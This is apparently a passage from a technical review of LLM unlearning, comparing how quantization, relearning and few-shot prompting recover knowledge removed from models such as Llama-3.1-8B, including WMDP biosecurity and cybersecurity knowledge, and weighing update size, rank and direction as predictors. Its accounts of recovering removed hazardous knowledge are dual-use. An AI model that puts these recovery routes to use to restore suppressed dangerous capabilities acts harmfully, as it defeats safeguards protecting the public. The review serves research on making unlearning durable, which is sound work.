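Suppose unlearning changes a weight by 0.001. With 4-bit rounding, the boundaries between rounded values are 0.0133 apart, so if the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two of them, the change crosses one with probability $0.001/0.0133$, or 7.5%. Of the weights changed by this amount, about 92.5% would therefore round to the same values as in the original model. With 8 bits, the boundaries are 0.00083 apart, so every change of 0.001 crosses at least one.

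Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, used this argument to explain why quantization can undo unlearning. They applied gradient ascent and NPO, each with a retain term, to the MUSE benchmark. The unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. They pointed out that unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of $10^{-5}$ or less, whereas the developers of Llama-3-8B pretrained it at a peak rate of $3\times10^{-4}$. They proposed applying a higher learning rate only to the modules most affected by the forget set, but found the results very sensitive to the settings.

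The argument is incomplete because the few weights that cross a boundary jump by a whole step. Averaged over all the weights, the change after rounding is $0.075\times0.0133=0.001$, the same as before, but its root-mean-square size is 0.0036, more than three times the original. Rounding therefore preserves the average change but adds noise larger than the change itself. A pattern spread across many weights could survive this, because much of the noise cancels when the matrix multiplies a vector. The share of weights that stay the same is therefore a poor measure of how much forgetting survives.

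A later experiment suggests that the failure can be avoided. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-2-7B and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. The LoRA update was merged into the weights before rounding, so it was subject to the same rounding errors. The table gives the results on the Harry Potter books. KL is a retain term that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's, and utility is accuracy on questions about the retain set.

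| Model version | Verbatim recall, full precision | Verbatim recall, 4-bit | Knowledge, full precision | Knowledge, 4-bit | Utility, full precision | Utility, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 94.8 | 47.1 | 36.4 | 69.6 | 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent with KL, all weights | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 | 23.6 | 62.1 | 44.1 |
| Gradient ascent with KL, LoRA | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.2 | 50.3 |
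| NPO with ordinary retain term, all weights | 54.6 | 41.2 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| NPO with ordinary retain term, LoRA | 22.7 | 20.3 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 59.7 | 58.1 |

Abitante and colleagues present LoRA as a way to stop quantisation from restoring forgotten knowledge, but quantisation restored hardly any knowledge in their fully fine-tuned models. In the model unlearned with gradient ascent, verbatim recall stayed at zero after quantisation, compared with about 94.8 for the quantised original model. The score for knowledge of the books fell by 11 points. Zhang and colleagues had used the same method on the same books and found that knowledge retention rose from 13% to about 89% after quantisation. Different training settings are the most likely reason for the disagreement.

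LoRA did protect utility. With NPO, 4-bit rounding lowered the fully fine-tuned model's utility by ten points and the LoRA model's by less than two. This isn't evidence about whether forgetting lasts. NPO also produced less forgetting on MUSE's news articles with LoRA, where verbatim recall at full precision was 46.4, than with full fine-tuning, where it was 26.9.

The comparison can't isolate rank either. The LoRA runs used learning rates of $10^{-4}$ and above, compared with about $10^{-5}$ or less in typical full fine-tuning, and LoRA's scaling factor also multiplies the update. Abitante and colleagues expected both to make the updates larger. They tried ranks from 16 to 128 but report neither results for each rank nor the norms of the updates.

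Which weights change may also matter more than how much each one changes. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) uses the curvature of the loss to find the weights where small errors do the most harm. It adds noise to those weights during training so that the trained model is less sensitive to rounding. It also updates only the layers most important to the forget set.

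A model can also resist quantisation without resisting relearning. The image classifiers regained nearly all the forgotten pictures through training, but none through rounding their weights. As precision fell, their accuracy on the forget set stayed the same until about 8 bits, where the networks stopped working altogether.

### Dominant and minor components

The direction of the update is another possible explanation. Xiao and colleagues ran the forget set through Llama-3.1-8B and computed the principal components of the MLP activations. A few dominant components account for most of the variance, and many minor ones account for the rest. These components are directions in the activations, so they need not match the singular directions of $\Delta W$, but one can measure how much of $\Delta W$ lies along them.

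Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models. For a component $v_k$, the recovery ratio is

$$\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\;v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\;v_k\rangle}.$$

The measure of reversal for each component is 1 if relearning reverses the whole change along that component and 0 if it reverses none. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them, but much less along minor components.

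Their theory treats the model as approximately linear during both kinds of training. Unlearning should then change each component by a squared amount proportional to its variance $\sigma_k^2$. After $T$ relearning steps, the recovery ratio should be about

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant component. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is a hundred times smaller, so only 2.3% of the change is reversed. The reason is that a gradient is built from the activations, and a direction the activations rarely use gets little of it.

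The same reasoning applies to unlearning. A minor component is hard to change back because it is hard to change at all, so an unlearning method that works there has to apply stronger updates or amplify small gradients, and may end with a larger weight difference. This makes the effect of the update's direction hard to separate from the effect of its size.

Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, subtracts the mean and the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs to be orthogonal to the original ones. They also tested CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant components from the gradient instead of the loss. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where chance is 25%. Relearning used other questions from the forget set.

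| Method | MMLU | Cybersecurity, before relearning | Cybersecurity, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU with both | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
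| MLP Breaking with both | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU alone barely helped. Removing dominant components from the gradient helped much more with MLP Breaking, lowering accuracy after relearning by 19 points and preserving MMLU accuracy better. Most methods in the table produced about the same amount of forgetting before relearning, so the differences afterwards are informative about resistance to relearning. The most resistant model kept nearly all its MMLU accuracy, so resistance doesn't have to come from general damage.

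### Removing dominant directions from the gradient

RepSelect, from Sondej and colleagues, develops the gradient approach. For each MLP matrix, it adds up the forget-set gradient over one pass through the data and computes the SVD of the total. It then dampens the directions with the 512 largest singular values and changes the weights in a single step.

The damping multiplies the component along direction $i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is its singular value and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512. RepSelect does this once for the input directions and once for the output directions, so the singular value becomes

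$$\lambda_i\left(\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)^2=\frac{\lambda_{\min}^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

If only three directions were damped, with singular values of 10, 3 and 1, the new values would be 0.1, 0.33 and 1, which reverses their order. Damping one side alone would make all three equal to 1, as Choi and colleagues' spectral step does for the whole gradient. Unlearning with the spectral optimisers was also harder to reverse by relearning than unlearning with AdamW, and the two results may have the same cause. Both procedures should raise the stable rank of a step, so they alter rank as well as direction.

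Sondej and colleagues measured the share of each update's norm in the 50 most dominant activation components, counting only the part of the update within the top components they analysed. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 33–41% for four standard unlearning methods, 34% for an update that relearned the material, and about 6% for RepSelect. They conclude that standard methods change the directions that relearning restores.

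The pattern is less clear-cut in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where the top 50 components' share for relearning was only 17–27%, depending on the layer. An even spread over 400 components, the number analysed for the unlearning methods, would put 12.5% in the top 50, so relearning favours the dominant directions only moderately.

In Sondej and colleagues' measurements, activations on the forget set vary about four times as much as those on the retain set along the most dominant directions, but only 1.3 times as much along the least dominant ones measured. By that ratio, the dominant directions are more specific to the forget set, although the paper also describes them as shared with the retain set and the minor ones as specific to the forget set. Retain-set activations still vary more along the dominant directions than along the minor ones, so editing the dominant directions probably does more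 damage.

The main experiment set a fixed limit on how much each method could disturb the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. The original Llama-3.1-8B assigned a probability of 16.0% to the tokens of correct answers to WMDP's biosecurity questions. Within the limit, NPO lowered this to 13.6% and RepSelect lowered it to 1.7%. Ten epochs of relearning on separate questions raised RepSelect's figure to at most 3.3%, so the model regained at most about a ninth of the lost probability.

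This is impressive forgetting, but it is weak evidence that NPO's forgetting is easier to reverse, because NPO had removed so little. In a second relearning test, confined to the low-variance directions that RepSelect edits, NPO's figure rose from 13.6% to 13.7% and RepSelect's from 1.7% to 2.3%. For the same reason, NPO's smaller rise doesn't show that it is the more robust method.

The methods are better matched on a dataset of abusive replies about animals, where NPO lowered the probability of these replies from 15.6% to 12.4% and RepSelect lowered it to 12.8%. After ordinary relearning, the standard methods lost all their effect. With RepSelect, the probability rose to 17.8%, but this training also makes the original model more abusive, and Sondej and colleagues put the remaining reduction at about 13%. RepSelect's effect therefore lasted longer, though much of it was gone.

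The most direct test of direction restricted the unlearning update to one band of the gradient's singular directions at a time. Updates in lower-variance bands generally caused more forgetting, and the model regained less afterwards. An exception was Qwen3.5-9B on the abusive replies, where updates in higher-variance bands caused more forgetting at first but were easier to reverse. This exception supports the case that direction matters, because the lower-variance updates were harder to reverse even though they had caused less forgetting.

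Another result is evidence against using the share of an update in the dominant directions as a general predictor of how easily forgetting is reversed. When the prompt included five other questions with their answers, NPO's accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 13.9% to 51.1%, about the original model's level, with no change to the weights. SimNPO's rose only from 8.4% to 14.8%, and RepSelect's from 0.0% to 0.1%. NPO and SimNPO had similar shares of their updates in the dominant directions in the 3B model, so something else must explain why NPO's forgetting was so much easier to reverse. Sondej and colleagues tuned each method separately for this test, and the strength of the edits may have differed.

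### Reversal in a two-layer network

None of these experiments on language models compares the relearning update with $-\Delta W$ directly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make a comparison of this kind in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks small enough to interpret. They trained the networks on logical formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)" and treated each bracketed clause as a concept. The first-layer weights show which clauses a hidden unit detects.

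They made the networks forget one clause, then trained them only on examples of the others. With the task-vector method, the forgotten clause usually came back, typically after 14 epochs. With gradient ascent, it came back in just under half the runs. It never came back in networks trained from scratch to copy the original network's behaviour on the remaining clauses. The weights of those networks hardly resembled the original ones, while the other two methods left the pattern of weights nearly intact.

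For each hidden unit and clause, Kodama and colleagues measured how the relevant weights changed during erasure ($d_0$) and during further training ($d_f$). They split $d_f$ into parts parallel and orthogonal to $d_0$ and computed the ratio $\|d_f^{\parallel}\|/\|d_f\|$. With the task-vector method, this ratio, averaged over 13 set-ups, was between 0.96 and 1.00 after training on unrelated clauses. They conclude that further training reverses the erasure rather than changing the weights at random.

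The fraction is less remarkable than it would be in a large model. A clause of four variables gives vectors with only four entries, and two random directions in four dimensions would average 0.42. In a language model's matrices, with millions of entries, even 0.2 would be far above chance. The variables in a clause also play the same role, so training tends to raise or lower their weights together. Erasure and further training would then change the weights along the same line whatever happened to the forgotten clause. The fraction was almost as high for clauses that the network was never meant to forget. Because it ignores sign, continuing the erasure would also score as highly as reversing it. Reversal is plausible because the clause returned, but a signed cosine similarity would be better evidence.

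### Size, rank and direction compared

Direction has the best support as a predictor in language models. It is the only one of the three that researchers have deliberately varied in these models, both by filtering gradients and by confining updates to separate bands, and forgetting usually lasted longer when updates avoided the dominant directions. Comparable experiments on distance exist only for image classifiers. Rank has the least support, since none of these studies relates the stable rank or effective rank of a finished update to relearning, and results from the gradient methods suggest that flatter, higher-rank updates may be more durable.

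The evidence for direction is still provisional, because none of the experiments held the size of the update constant. Sondej and colleagues matched methods by how much they disturbed the model's behavior on ordinary text. An update along directions the model rarely uses on ordinary text can be much larger before it reaches the same limit. RepSelect may therefore have moved the weights further than NPO, and if it did, distance could also explain its results. RepSelect also used plain gradient descent, while the methods it was compared with used AdamW.

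The missing comparison would use one language model and one forget set, and produce updates with equal forgetting, equal utility and equal Frobenius norm in each matrix. Some updates would lie mostly along dominant components and others along minor ones, with spectra as similar as possible. The updated models and a retrained model would then get the same further training. Repeating the experiment with direction fixed and the norm varied would test the effect of the update's size, and varying only the spectrum would test the effect of its rank.

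Exact matching may be difficult, since changing the direction of an update also changes what it does. An easier experiment could use the unlearned TOFU models released with OpenUnlearning. One could compute the norm, stable rank and share in dominant components of each model's update, put all the models through the same relearning procedure, and check which measurement still predicts the relearning result among models that had forgotten equally well.
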